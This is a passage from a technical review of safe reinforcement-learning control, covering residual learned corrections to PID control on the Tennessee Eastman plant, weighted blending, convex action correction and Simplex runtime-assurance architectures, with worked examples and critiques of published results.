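In *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) adapted their engine design, which decided whether to replace an engine, for continuous control. The new controller must keep adjusting valves that can be set anywhere from closed to fully open. An input-output hidden Markov model again determines when the learned controller acts, but the learned controller now adds a correction to the output of a PID controller, which runs throughout.

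The paper appeared as a preprint, and Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher published a journal version in *IET Control Theory and Applications* in 2026. The journal abstract describes the same framework, simulated plant and three lines of experiment. The preprint calls the last experiment a comparison with the state of the art, while the journal abstract calls it an ablation study, which removes parts of a design to find out what each contributes. "Ablation study" fits better, since every method compared, apart from the PID controller, combines parts of the researchers' own design. The abstract gives no figures, so those that follow are from the preprint.

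### One valve in the Tennessee Eastman plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer model of a chemical plant. Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. Gaseous feeds react to form two liquid products, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, so trouble in one part of the plant spreads to the others. The model has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, most of them valve positions. It shuts down if a pressure, temperature or level passes its limit.

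Abbas and colleagues changed only the control loop that sets the valve on feed A. The disturbance is a sudden partial loss of that feed, and the controller has to open the valve to restore the flow. They chose disturbances of 65% and 70% because these are close to the point where the controller reaches its limits and the plant shuts down.

The reward at each step, every 36 seconds of plant time, is the total distance of the measurements from their setpoints, with the sign reversed:

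r = −Σ |measurement − setpoint|

A perfect score is therefore 0. In the first experiment, the sum includes only the flow of feed A. In the other two, the controller receives all 41 measurements.

### From the PID controller's record to a learned correction

Training starts from a record of the plant under PID control and uses TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), a learning algorithm suited to continuous actions. TD3 trains an *actor*, the network that outputs the valve adjustment, and a *critic*, which estimates the value Q of that adjustment. The actor first learns to imitate the PID controller by behavioural cloning.

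Cloning has a weakness when reward-based learning begins. The actor starts to visit situations that are missing from the record, and a poorly trained critic may then pull it away from the behaviour it copied. The *cycle of learning*, a method from 2020 that Abbas and colleagues adopt, keeps the imitation term in place during both phases by adding three losses:

L = ½ (a_network − a_PID)² − Q(s, a) + ½ (target − Q(s, a))²

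The first term penalises departures from the PID controller's action. The second rewards actions that the critic rates highly, and the third corrects the critic. During later training, a quarter of each batch still comes from recorded PID data.

The imitation term is an awkward fit for a correction added to the PID output. If the network copied the PID controller perfectly, the plant would receive twice the PID output, and a valve that should open by 20 points would open by 40. A correction would more naturally start at zero. The critic can counteract the doubling because it evaluates the sum of the two outputs, but the imitation term and the critic term still favour different network outputs.

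The same record trains the hidden Markov model, which here has four states. For the engines, the state that contained the last cycle before failure was labeled "failure". A plant under PID control usually doesn't fail, so to find the dangerous state, Abbas and colleagues instead trained a value function on the record and averaged its estimates over the moments in each hidden state.

| Hidden state | Mean value | Standard deviation |
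|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 5.39 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −26.08 | 21.76 |

Only state 3 has a negative mean, so the supervisor treats it as abnormal. The method is useful because it needs no record of failures and nobody has to inspect 41 measurements to find the bad state. But the cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary. The published reward is never positive, so the sum of future rewards should be zero or less in all four states. Abbas and colleagues must have shifted or rescaled the numbers, or else the value network was inaccurate. State 3 is clearly the worst, but a different shift could have put state 1 below zero as well. State 1 also has a wide spread around its low mean, so it probably includes some bad moments that the supervisor leaves to the PID controller alone.

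In operation, the model picks the most probable hidden state at each step, and the valve receives

action = PID output + g × learned correction

where g is 1 in state 3 and 0 in the others. As with the pump under a replacement calendar, a missed detection leaves the plant no worse off than before, while a false alarm brings in a network with no training for that situation.

### Why the PID controller's output returns at 70%

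The first experiment left out the supervisor, so the correction was always active. Abbas and colleagues trained the network for 150 episodes with the feed loss at 65% and tested it at 65% and 70%. The table shows average rewards over ten runs.

| Controller | 65% disturbance | 70% disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| PID alone | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned controller alone | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| PID plus learned correction | −1.85 | −6.25 |

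At 65%, the learned controller alone has a penalty about 85% lower than the PID controller's, mainly because it reacts sooner. At 70%, its penalty is nearly five times larger than at 65%, and it fails to bring the flow back to normal. The hybrid also gets worse, but its penalty is half the learned controller's.

Abbas and colleagues call this effect autonomous synchronisation, but ordinary feedback is enough to explain it, and no part of the system has to recognise that the disturbance is unfamiliar. Suppose the valve must be 80% open to make up for the 65% loss, and the network has learned to supply all 80 points. The flow is then at its setpoint, the error is zero, and the PID output falls to zero, as it did in the experiment. Now suppose the larger loss needs an opening of 90%. The network was not trained on this case and still supplies about 80 points. The flow stays low, so the PID controller's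 integral term accumulates the error, and the controller's output rises until it provides the missing 10 points.

This only works if the PID controller can compensate for the network's error. In the experiment, the network corrected too little, and the test went only five percentage points beyond the training disturbance. The scores also exclude the start of each run, when the two controllers were still settling and the hybrid's flow was not yet steady. Abbas and colleagues attribute this phase to the simulation's initial settings and excluded the same period for the other controllers, but performance during this phase would matter in a real plant.

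### What the supervisor adds

In the second experiment the network received all 41 measurements. Without the supervisor, it had not learned a good policy after 250 episodes and performed worse than the PID controller it was supposed to improve. With the supervisor, which restricted training and use to state 3, it learned one in 50 episodes, and the flow hardly left its setpoint. Abbas and colleagues say that the framework identifies the abnormal situation before it develops, but the loss of feed starts at a random moment, so earlier measurements could not predict it. The model probably detects the loss from its first effects on the measurements, before the flow has moved far.

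The hidden Markov model learned to recognize abnormal operation from a plant under PID control, where a loss of feed leaves visible errors. A good correction removes those errors, so the model could classify the plant as normal and turn the correction off while the feed is still short. The errors would then return. The preprint doesn't report how many times the supervisor switched, or its rates of missed detections and false alarms.

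The third experiment compares combinations of the parts at a disturbance of 65%, after 300 training episodes. Each learned controller acts either all the time or only in state 3, and either adds to the PID output or replaces it. The rows differ in how the network uses imitation.

| Imitation | State 3 only, added to PID | State 3 only, replaces PID | Always on, added to PID | Always on, replaces PID |
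|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14,342 ± 334 | −14,364 ± 348 | −21,845 ± 8,230 | −20,702 ± 6,008 |
| Cloning first | −14,340 ± 324 | −14,370 ± 360 | −21,745 ± 6,634 | −20,716 ± 5,965 |
| Cycle of learning | −14,274 ± 350 | −14,956 ± 294 | −17,188 ± 662 | −17,178 ± 701 |

The PID controller alone scored −14,942 ± 323. The best hybrid's penalty was 668 points smaller, a reduction of about 4.5%. Every learned controller that acted all the time did worse than the PID controller. Plain TD3, with no supervisor, imitation or PID output, scored −20,702.

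Most of the difference comes from the supervisor. Restricting plain TD3 to state 3 improved its score by more than 6,300 points. Adding the PID output to the restricted version gained another 22 points, and then adding the cycle of learning gained another 68. Five of the six restricted versions scored within 96 points of each other, and each has a stated spread of more than 300. Abbas and colleagues conclude that residual control and the cycle of learning each improve performance further, but the differences are too small to rank the versions. The sixth version, which used the cycle of learning and replaced the PID output in state 3, scored no better than the PID controller, perhaps because the imitation term kept its behavior close to that controller's.

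Part of the supervisor's benefit comes from leaving the PID controller in charge of a plant it already runs well. A supervisor that never activated the network would score −14,942, better than any learned controller that was always on. The learned correction adds about 600 points to that score.

Even that gain is uncertain. Abbas and colleagues trained every model with the same random seed, so each score comes from a single training run. The spreads don't show how much the result would change with retraining, and two runs of the same deep reinforcement learning algorithm can differ considerably. The reward formula also adds the errors of the different measurements without weights. Unless the code rescales them, a pressure in thousands of kilopascals can outweigh the feed flow that the valve is meant to control, so 4.5% could correspond to a large or a small improvement in the flow. They also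 tested the complete system, with its supervisor, only at the disturbance on which it had trained.

Final scores may understate how much residual control helps during training. Abbas and colleagues observed that versions without the PID output performed poorly in the first few episodes and then recovered. Those early episodes would be dangerous in a real plant, especially because the supervisor lets the network explore only when the plant is already in trouble.

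### Why the PID controller can't overrule the correction

Two always-on versions in the table scored about −21,800 even though both ran the PID controller at full strength. The PID controller, which Abbas and colleagues describe as a safety net, cannot block the learned output. It only responds to the effect on the flow after that output has reached the valve.

Suppose a valve has to be 45% open. If the correction is 30 points, the PID controller settles at 15 and the flow is right. If the correction is 70 points, the PID output falls to zero, its minimum, and the valve stays at 70%. The PID controller can cancel an error only within its output range, and only if the error changes slowly enough for it to follow. A network that swings between extremes every 36 seconds could therefore prevent the PID controller from cancelling the error, even without exceeding that range. The stability argument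 of Johannink and colleagues has this gap, as mentioned earlier.

An independent comparison with repeated training runs also found that a learned correction introduced failures that the conventional controller alone would have avoided. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, tested residual control on four simulated problems: two models of blood glucose, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a moving cart. The conventional controller was model predictive control, and on its own it never broke a safety limit in the first 100 training episodes. With an unrestricted learned correction added, an average of 3.6 to 7.8 episodes out of 100 ended in a violation. The conventional controller still helped a great deal, since soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, failed in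 99 of 100 episodes on the reactor.

Another way to keep the PID structure is to build it into the network. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) add a PID layer to the learned policy and report better performance and robustness. The structure alone does not guarantee stability, because PID control with badly chosen gains can still make a process oscillate.

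### Limiting the size of the correction

The simplest remedy is a fixed limit on the correction. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control for a Cable-Driven Lower-Limb Rehabilitation Robot Model* (2026) limits the learned torque at each joint separately. The study notes that such limits do not prove that the correction is always smaller than the conventional controller's output. When that output is close to zero, even a tightly limited correction is larger. The study therefore measures the ratio between the two in each simulation.

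A limit that scales with the conventional controller's output avoids this. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2022) uses such a limit. If the limit is 20%, for example, a conventional output of 40 allows a total between 32 and 48. When the conventional output is zero, the correction is also zero, and it can never reverse the direction of the action. The study proves stability for a broad class of motion-control systems and tests the method on a slider-crank, a mechanism that turns rotation into back-and-forth movement.

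Limiting the correction to a fraction of the PID output reduces the possible improvement. In the first Tennessee Eastman experiment, the network took over the whole task and the PID output fell to zero. A relative limit prevents this, because the correction would have to fall to zero along with the PID output. At 20%, the conventional controller must supply at least five-sixths of any action that the correction increases. Such a limit suits a conventional controller that is roughly right and needs adjustment, but not one that reacts too late.

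Neither kind of limit establishes how large a correction the system can tolerate. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, derive this from the conventional controller's stability analysis. Their robot arm uses model predictive control with a disturbance observer, which estimates outside forces and cancels them. The observer filters out anything faster than about 1.8 cycles per second, so it misses quick vibrations, and it also handles friction poorly. The learned part only has to cancel the disturbances that remain. In the Tennessee Eastman design, by contrast, the network and the PID controller have the same goal, with no defined division of work between them.

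The analysis uses V, the lowest cost that the predictive controller can achieve from the current situation. V is zero when the arm is exactly on its path and grows with the tracking error x. From one step to the next,

change in V ≤ −c ‖x‖² + k ‖d‖

where d is the disturbance that remains uncancelled, c measures how strongly the controller reduces the error, and k measures how much a disturbance can increase the cost. As long as the first term is larger, V falls and the arm returns towards its path. To keep the error from settling outside a radius r, the remaining disturbance must satisfy

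‖d‖ ≤ c r² / k

Halving the permitted error therefore cuts the permitted disturbance to a quarter. A learned correction in the right direction reduces d, while one in the wrong direction increases it by up to the full size of the correction. A hard limit on the correction's size can protect the system even when the network's output is entirely wrong, so long as the limit is small enough to keep d within the permitted disturbance in that worst case. Kim and colleagues compute a limit from the arm's current state and cut off any output beyond it, which takes one short calculation per step.

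On a real six-joint arm, the method reduced the tracking error by 27.8% without further training after simulation. When the base vibrated, which never happened in training, the reduction was 38.0%. The limit on the correction provides its guarantee only in a region where V behaves smoothly and the controller works as assumed. Kim and colleagues say that computing this region for a six-joint arm is intractable, so they assume that it exists and use measurements to check that V falls during operation.

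### Weighting the two controllers by experience

Other designs blend the controllers' outputs instead of adding a correction. Okafor and Alowaifeer, in *Control Optimization of Steam Boilers via Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted combination of a learned controller, a PID controller and an adaptive controller that makes the boiler follow a reference model. The method that Tian and colleagues propose, RL-AR, learns a separate weight for each situation:

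action = β(s) × conventional + (1 − β(s)) × learned

In the notation used earlier, g is 1 − β(s). The conventional controller is model predictive control with an approximate model of the system. A small network sets β, which starts close to 1 everywhere, so at first the conventional controller almost entirely determines the action. Training then adjusts β to increase the critic's estimate of future reward. Most of the training data comes from common situations, where β falls once the learned action is better. β stays near 1 in situations that are rarely visited.

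The Tennessee Eastman supervisor activates the network when the plant is abnormal, which is usually when data are scarce. RL-AR does nearly the opposite, relying on the conventional controller when a situation is unfamiliar. Which is better depends on what the conventional controller does badly. If a PID controller handles normal operation well but reacts too slowly to a lost feed, a learned correction is most useful in the same cases where RL-AR would take longest to apply it. A predictive controller that is safe but inefficient would benefit from learning mainly in everyday operation.

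Over five training runs, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 episodes of any of the four problems. Its final policy was also much better than predictive control alone. On the reactor it scored −0.10 per step, against −8.78 for predictive control and −1.74 for soft actor-critic. Tian and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the blend's expected reward can differ from the conventional controller's:

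difference ≤ K × (1 − β) × |learned action − conventional action|

With β close to 1, even a very poor learned action makes little difference. But K grows with the number of possible states, so the formula gives no usable number for a reactor with continuous readings. The formula also bounds only the reward, and a policy that loses little reward on average can still sometimes cross a safety limit.

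Safety during training depends on the accuracy of the predictive controller's model. To test this, Tian and colleagues changed two parameters of the simulated glucose patient but left the controller's model unchanged. Failures appeared only when both parameters were at or below three-eighths of their values in the model, but in the worst combinations all 100 episodes failed. The predictive controller caused these failures because its predictions were wrong, and a high β gave it more weight than the learned controller, which was performing better.

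The protection also fades as training succeeds. If the learned policy becomes optimal, the best value of β is 0, and the predictive controller no longer affects the action. This lets RL-AR eventually match unrestricted learning, but if conditions change after training, such as when a heat exchanger fouls, the plant may be running under a learned controller with no fallback. The weight β depends on estimated reward, and the method does not separately check whether current conditions still resemble the training data.

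### Correcting the learned controller's action

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) reverse the arrangement, so that the learned policy proposes an action and a second model corrects it. They test this on a simulated reactor that releases heat as it makes a polymer. The reactor normally runs at 350 to 355 kelvin, and at about 365 kelvin the reaction can run away. The controller sets the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction.

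The policies learn only from records of 100 simulated runs for each of three tasks: starting the reactor and changing the product grade in either direction. The runs used proportional-integral (PI) controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term) with randomly chosen gains, so some runs are good and others are sluggish. Durkin and colleagues trained one policy by behavioural cloning and another by implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the records.

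The same records train the second model, which predicts a cost: the distance of the polymer concentration and the temperature from their setpoints. For any given state, the predicted cost is a *convex* function of the action, so its graph has the shape of a bowl and has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. At each step the program moves the proposed action downhill:

corrected action = proposed action − η × slope of the predicted cost

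For example, suppose the predicted cost is (a − 2)², where a is the change in coolant temperature, and the policy proposes a = 0. The slope there is −4, so with η = 0.1 the corrected action is 0.4. A larger η moves the action closer to 2 and further from the policy's proposal. Durkin and colleagues had to tune η because overly large steps caused overshoot and instability.

The convex shape makes the cost model less accurate. On the grade change examined most closely, its average error was 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. The convex model still led to better control, because the ordinary network's slopes were weak and erratic, and for the coolant temperature they often pointed the opposite way. A model can predict costs well from the reactor's state alone but contain little information about the effect of a different action, which is all a correction uses.

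Each score below is an average over the three tasks, on a scale where 0 is the worst PI run in the records and 100 is the best.

| Policy | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved a poor policy and barely changed the average score of a good one. During start-up, it lowered the good policy's average slightly, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1, which matters more for safety. The average PI run scored 44.5, so implicit Q-learning clearly beat PI controllers with random gains, but the best PI run in the records scored higher than implicit Q-learning's average.

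Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer and compare the predicted cost to a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that engineers use to prove stability by showing that it always decreases. But they did not train it as one, and nothing ensures that the real cost falls when the predicted cost does. The cost measures distance from the setpoint and has no separate term for the runaway temperature. With the correction, the cloned policy reached its target sooner but overshot more in the early stages. The temperature stayed within safe bounds in every run, but in a reactor only 10 kelvin from runaway, a correction that increases overshoot also needs an explicit temperature limit.

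## The Simplex architecture: a learned controller by default and a trusted one in reserve

A temperature limit protects a reactor only if the controller responds while cooling can still keep the temperature below the limit. The Simplex architecture, which uses the learned controller by default, addresses this timing problem.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex began as a way to change software in a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had improved a process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

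Backup computers did not solve this problem. Plants that needed high reliability often ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded two and the new program had a bug, the plant used the faulty output. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They instead judged a new controller by the state of the plant, so its outputs could differ from the old controller's as long as the plant stayed within its limits. They demonstrated this with software that balanced a pendulum, and audience members could insert any bug into the new controller without making the balancing worse.

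In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a simple check confirms that its output is in order and a timer stops it when it takes too long. If the output is out of order or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the data instead.

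A control system often has no quick way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to let the system carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still stabilise the resulting state. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

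Papers on Simplex call the learned controller the *high-performance* or *advanced* controller. They call the fallback the *safe*, *baseline* or *high-assurance* controller, and the supervisor the *decision module*. Engineers must know the situations from which the fallback can keep the system safe.

### The safety argument

The argument depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of situations from which the fallback can keep the system within its safety limits. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set of states, R, such that R contains no unsafe state and, if the fallback acts in any state in R, the next state is also in R.

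The argument has four premises:

1. The system starts inside R.
2. The supervisor switches before the system leaves R, by rejecting every learned action that would make the next state fall outside it.
3. The fallback keeps the system inside R after it takes over.
4. The model and the sensors are accurate enough to show whether a state is in R and where an action leads.

At each step the supervisor either accepts the learned action or switches to the fallback, and in both cases the next state is in R. The same holds at every later step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

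The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the learned controller, so engineers can replace or retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as the network's software can't interfere with the other two parts. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple software. If the network gets stuck in an endless loop, for instance, the processor must still run the fallback on time. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software a higher priority on the processor.

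The third premise requires more than stability. A stable controller eventually brings the system back to its target, but it may cross a safety limit on the way. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* points out, a robot can follow a path stably but still swing from side to side and hit an obstacle.

### A trolley that must stop in time

Consider a trolley on a straight track that must not pass a limit at 10 m. Its top speed is 2 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s². The learned controller drives it, and the fallback applies the brakes fully. At top speed the stopping distance is

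v² / (2a) = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m

The recoverable region therefore ends at 8 m for a trolley at top speed. At 1 m/s the trolley needs only 0.5 m to stop, so the region extends to 9.5 m.

If the supervisor checks the trolley every 0.5 s, it can't wait until 8 m, because the trolley travels 1 m between checks. A trolley at 7.1 m would reach 8.1 m by the next check and stop at 10.1 m. At top speed, the switch must therefore come by

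10 − 2 − 1 = 7 m

A further delay of 0.5 s, perhaps from slow brakes, adds another metre of travel and moves the switching point to 6 m. The supervisor itself can cause delays of this size. For three computers that monitor one another, Sha and colleagues prove that a faulty controller is removed from control within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. With a period of 0.5 s, this can take up to 1 s, or 2 m of travel, which also requires a switch at 6 m.

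If the brakes respond at once but give only half the assumed force, the stopping distance doubles to 4 m. A trolley just short of 7 m at one check is just short of 8 m at the next, and it stops at almost 12 m. The supervisor has applied its rule correctly, but the fourth premise is false because the model of the brakes is wrong. Planning for half the braking force would move the switching point to 5 m, and the learned controller would lose 2 m of track at top speed even when the brakes worked well.

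The supervisor is less restrictive if it also checks the proposed action. At 7.5 m, a rule based only on position and speed takes control from the learned controller even if that controller is about to brake fully. Phan and colleagues describe a supervisor that simulates the proposed action for one time step and rejects it only if the resulting state is outside R. If the system's response is uncertain, the supervisor has to compute every state the system could reach in that step, which takes longer.

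### Retraining a network on its rejected actions

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues returns control to the network automatically, and retrains the network while the fallback controller is running. During this time the network still proposes actions, but the system doesn't carry them out. A simulator predicts where each action would have led, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

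Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s, from which it can stop in 0.2 m. The fallback brakes, turns the rover in a randomly chosen safe direction and drives on. To be recoverable, the rover must be able to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus 0.01 m for parts of an obstacle that lie between two sensor beams. At top speed the supervisor therefore rejects any action that would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle.

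The supervisor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs. The fallback was in control for 70,974 time steps, and the network received one update at each step. Phan and colleagues then ran versions of the network without the supervisor from the same 1,000 starting points and stopped each run at the first unrecoverable action.

| Version of the network | Unrecoverable action | Reached the target | Ran out of time |
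|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| After about 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |
| After 3 million more steps of ordinary training | 78 | 879 | 43 |

Retraining was far more efficient than continuing the ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to retraining's focus on situations near the edge of the recoverable region, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the tests didn't measure how well the improvement carries over to a new layout. The retrained network still needs the supervisor, because it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs.

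The penalty is essential to this result. In an experiment on a pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared it with the simpler method of replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and training the network on the replacement. Networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. The networks trained on replacements had never learned how bad their own unsafe actions were, much like the pump controller that never encountered a badly worn bearing.

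The second main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. The controller can't remove insulin it has already given, so the most the fallback can do is turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off from then on. The supervisor checks this by simulation.

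Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the network's initial training early, and it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. During retraining, the supervisor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and never after that. The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 switches if the network updates at every step under the fallback. The patient model is also simple. It is linear and deterministic, covers only the time between meals, and lets the controller read every variable exactly.

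The guarantee in the pancreas example is narrow because the recoverable region covers only low glucose, and a pump that stays off does nothing to prevent high glucose. This fallback is safe for a while but can't treat the patient indefinitely, so the design needs a way to switch back to the learned controller.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a fallback

Engineers can derive the recoverable region of a braking trolley from a formula, but this is much harder for a fallback that solves an optimisation problem at every step or is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove anything about the fallback in advance by having the supervisor check a specific plan at each step.

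The learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a sequence that should leave the system permanently safe. The supervisor simulates the sequence. If every simulated state is safe and the system can continue safely after the last command, the supervisor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise it discards the new sequence and continues with the one it stored earlier.

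The trolley's plan might be to continue at 2 m/s for 0.5 s and then brake to a halt. From 6.8 m, this plan would stop the trolley at 9.8 m, so the supervisor accepts it. Half a second later the trolley is at 7.8 m, and a new plan of the same kind would stop it at 10.8 m. The supervisor rejects the new plan and takes the next command from the stored one, which is to brake, so the trolley stops at 9.8 m as predicted.

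Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the supervisor accepts only plans that are permanently safe. The supervisor needs an accurate model to meet the second condition. If the fallback produces a bad plan, or none in time, the supervisor still has the previous safe plan. A faulty fallback therefore interrupts the learned controller more often but does not cause an accident. The theorem would also hold for a useless supervisor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan.

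In the first test, simulated robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and crossed to the opposite side. Both controllers used model predictive control, and Mehmood and colleagues made them unreliable by cutting their optimisation short. With 12 robots, the supervisor rejected the new plan 10 times and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between two robots was 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7.

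In the second test, simulated F-16 aircraft fly towards the centre of a circle. The default controller steers each aircraft to a point on the far side, which would cause a collision. Here the neural networks serve as the fallback. They were compressed from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the comparison system, the networks override the default controller without a supervisor that checks plans.

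| Aircraft | Closest distance without plan checks | Closest distance with plan checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The limit was 1,500 ft. With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed a near collision, partly because they were designed mainly for two. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours, while the plan checks allowed much more direct paths.

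The margins are small because the method intervenes only when a plan would break the limit. Half a foot is enough in a perfect simulation, but an aircraft at 807 ft/s covers that distance in less than a thousandth of a second, so a real system would have to account for errors in measurement and in the model. Mehmood and colleagues included such errors for one situation with seven robots. Computing all the positions the robots could reach took about 1.5 ms with uncertain sensor readings and 2 ms with disturbances to their movement. The robots choose a new action every 300 ms, so there would be ample time for either computation.

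Timing is a more serious problem for the aircraft. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers choose a new action every 2 s. In that time, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could cover only about the next 7 s of flight. At the fastest intended turn rate of 3° per second, an aircraft would turn only about 22° in those 7 s, which is probably too little to complete a plan that ends with all the aircraft flying away from each other. Faster code or more processors could solve this. Until then, an unfinished check would leave the aircraft on their stored plan, which is safe but doesn't take them where they need to go.

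### A delivery robot that stays close to its path

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. Its network was trained on simulated data from existing controllers. The fallback, *pure pursuit*, steers towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed.

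They estimated the recoverable region by simulating the fallback from 11,907 combinations of distance, angle and position along the path on each of 100 random paths, for a total of 1,190,700 runs. For each starting state, they recorded the largest deviation from the path and the time the robot took to settle. Some runs never settled, so they excluded those starting states from the region. Within the remaining region, the largest deviation was 0.681 m. The robot can travel 0.05 m in one control period, so the supervisor switches when the predicted deviation under the fallback exceeds 0.631 m. A robot close to its path may therefore trigger a switch if it is heading away at a steep angle.

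The researchers tested this in 30 simulated runs on a smooth curve and 30 on a track with right-angled corners. They also tested a second network, whose training they had stopped early so that it would behave unsafely. The table gives the largest deviation from the path and the average speed.

| Controller | Deviation, curve | Speed, curve | Deviation, corners | Speed, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
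| Fallback alone | 0.202 m | 0.498 m/s | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 0.227 m | 0.544 m/s | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.192 m | 0.543 m/s | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.875 m | 0.784 m/s | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.589 m | 0.589 m/s | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept even the undertrained network within 1 m of the path, but the deviation of 0.936 m was well above the worst case of 0.681 m predicted in simulation. The researchers explain that the random paths contained no corners as sharp as those on the track. The third premise was therefore not fully met, and the robot stayed within its limit only because the limit was wider than the estimate.

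The learned controller also contributed little. On the curve, Simplex was 9% faster than the fallback alone and slightly more accurate, but on the track with corners it was no faster and strayed further from the path. *Regulated pure pursuit*, an existing variant of the fallback that adjusts its speed to the curvature, averaged 0.949 m/s on the same corners with a largest deviation of 0.734 m. This conventional controller was nearly twice as fast as Simplex and also stayed within the limit, but its recoverable region was not analysed in the same way.

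### Measured delays on a pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, also from 2025, reports tests on physical machines. The researchers ran the neural network and the safety software in two isolated virtual machines on one computer. Only the safety software could operate the motors, so a crash or cyber-attack on the neural network's side could not directly affect them.

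The first machine was a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright. The designers approximated its recoverable region with an ellipsoid, which reduces the check to one number:

instability index = xᵀPx

Here x lists the two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix that the designers computed from the fallback and a model of the pendulum. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced, and the supervisor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1.

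The controller sends a new motor command every 4 ms. Across 10,000 measurements, the cycle from the safety software to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest finished with about 0.02 ms to spare. These measurements don't prove that a cycle can never take longer. The supervisor runs every 2 ms and also checks whether the network has delivered a fresh output, so it can treat a late one as a fault.

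The supervisor does not predict the next state, although the designers acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires this prediction. They omitted it because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid lies well inside the true recoverable region. This is like switching the trolley at 8 m because its brakes are probably stronger than assumed. They saw no failure in their experiments, and when they varied the model's parameters by 5% in simulation, they found no state inside the ellipsoid from which the fallback could not recover.

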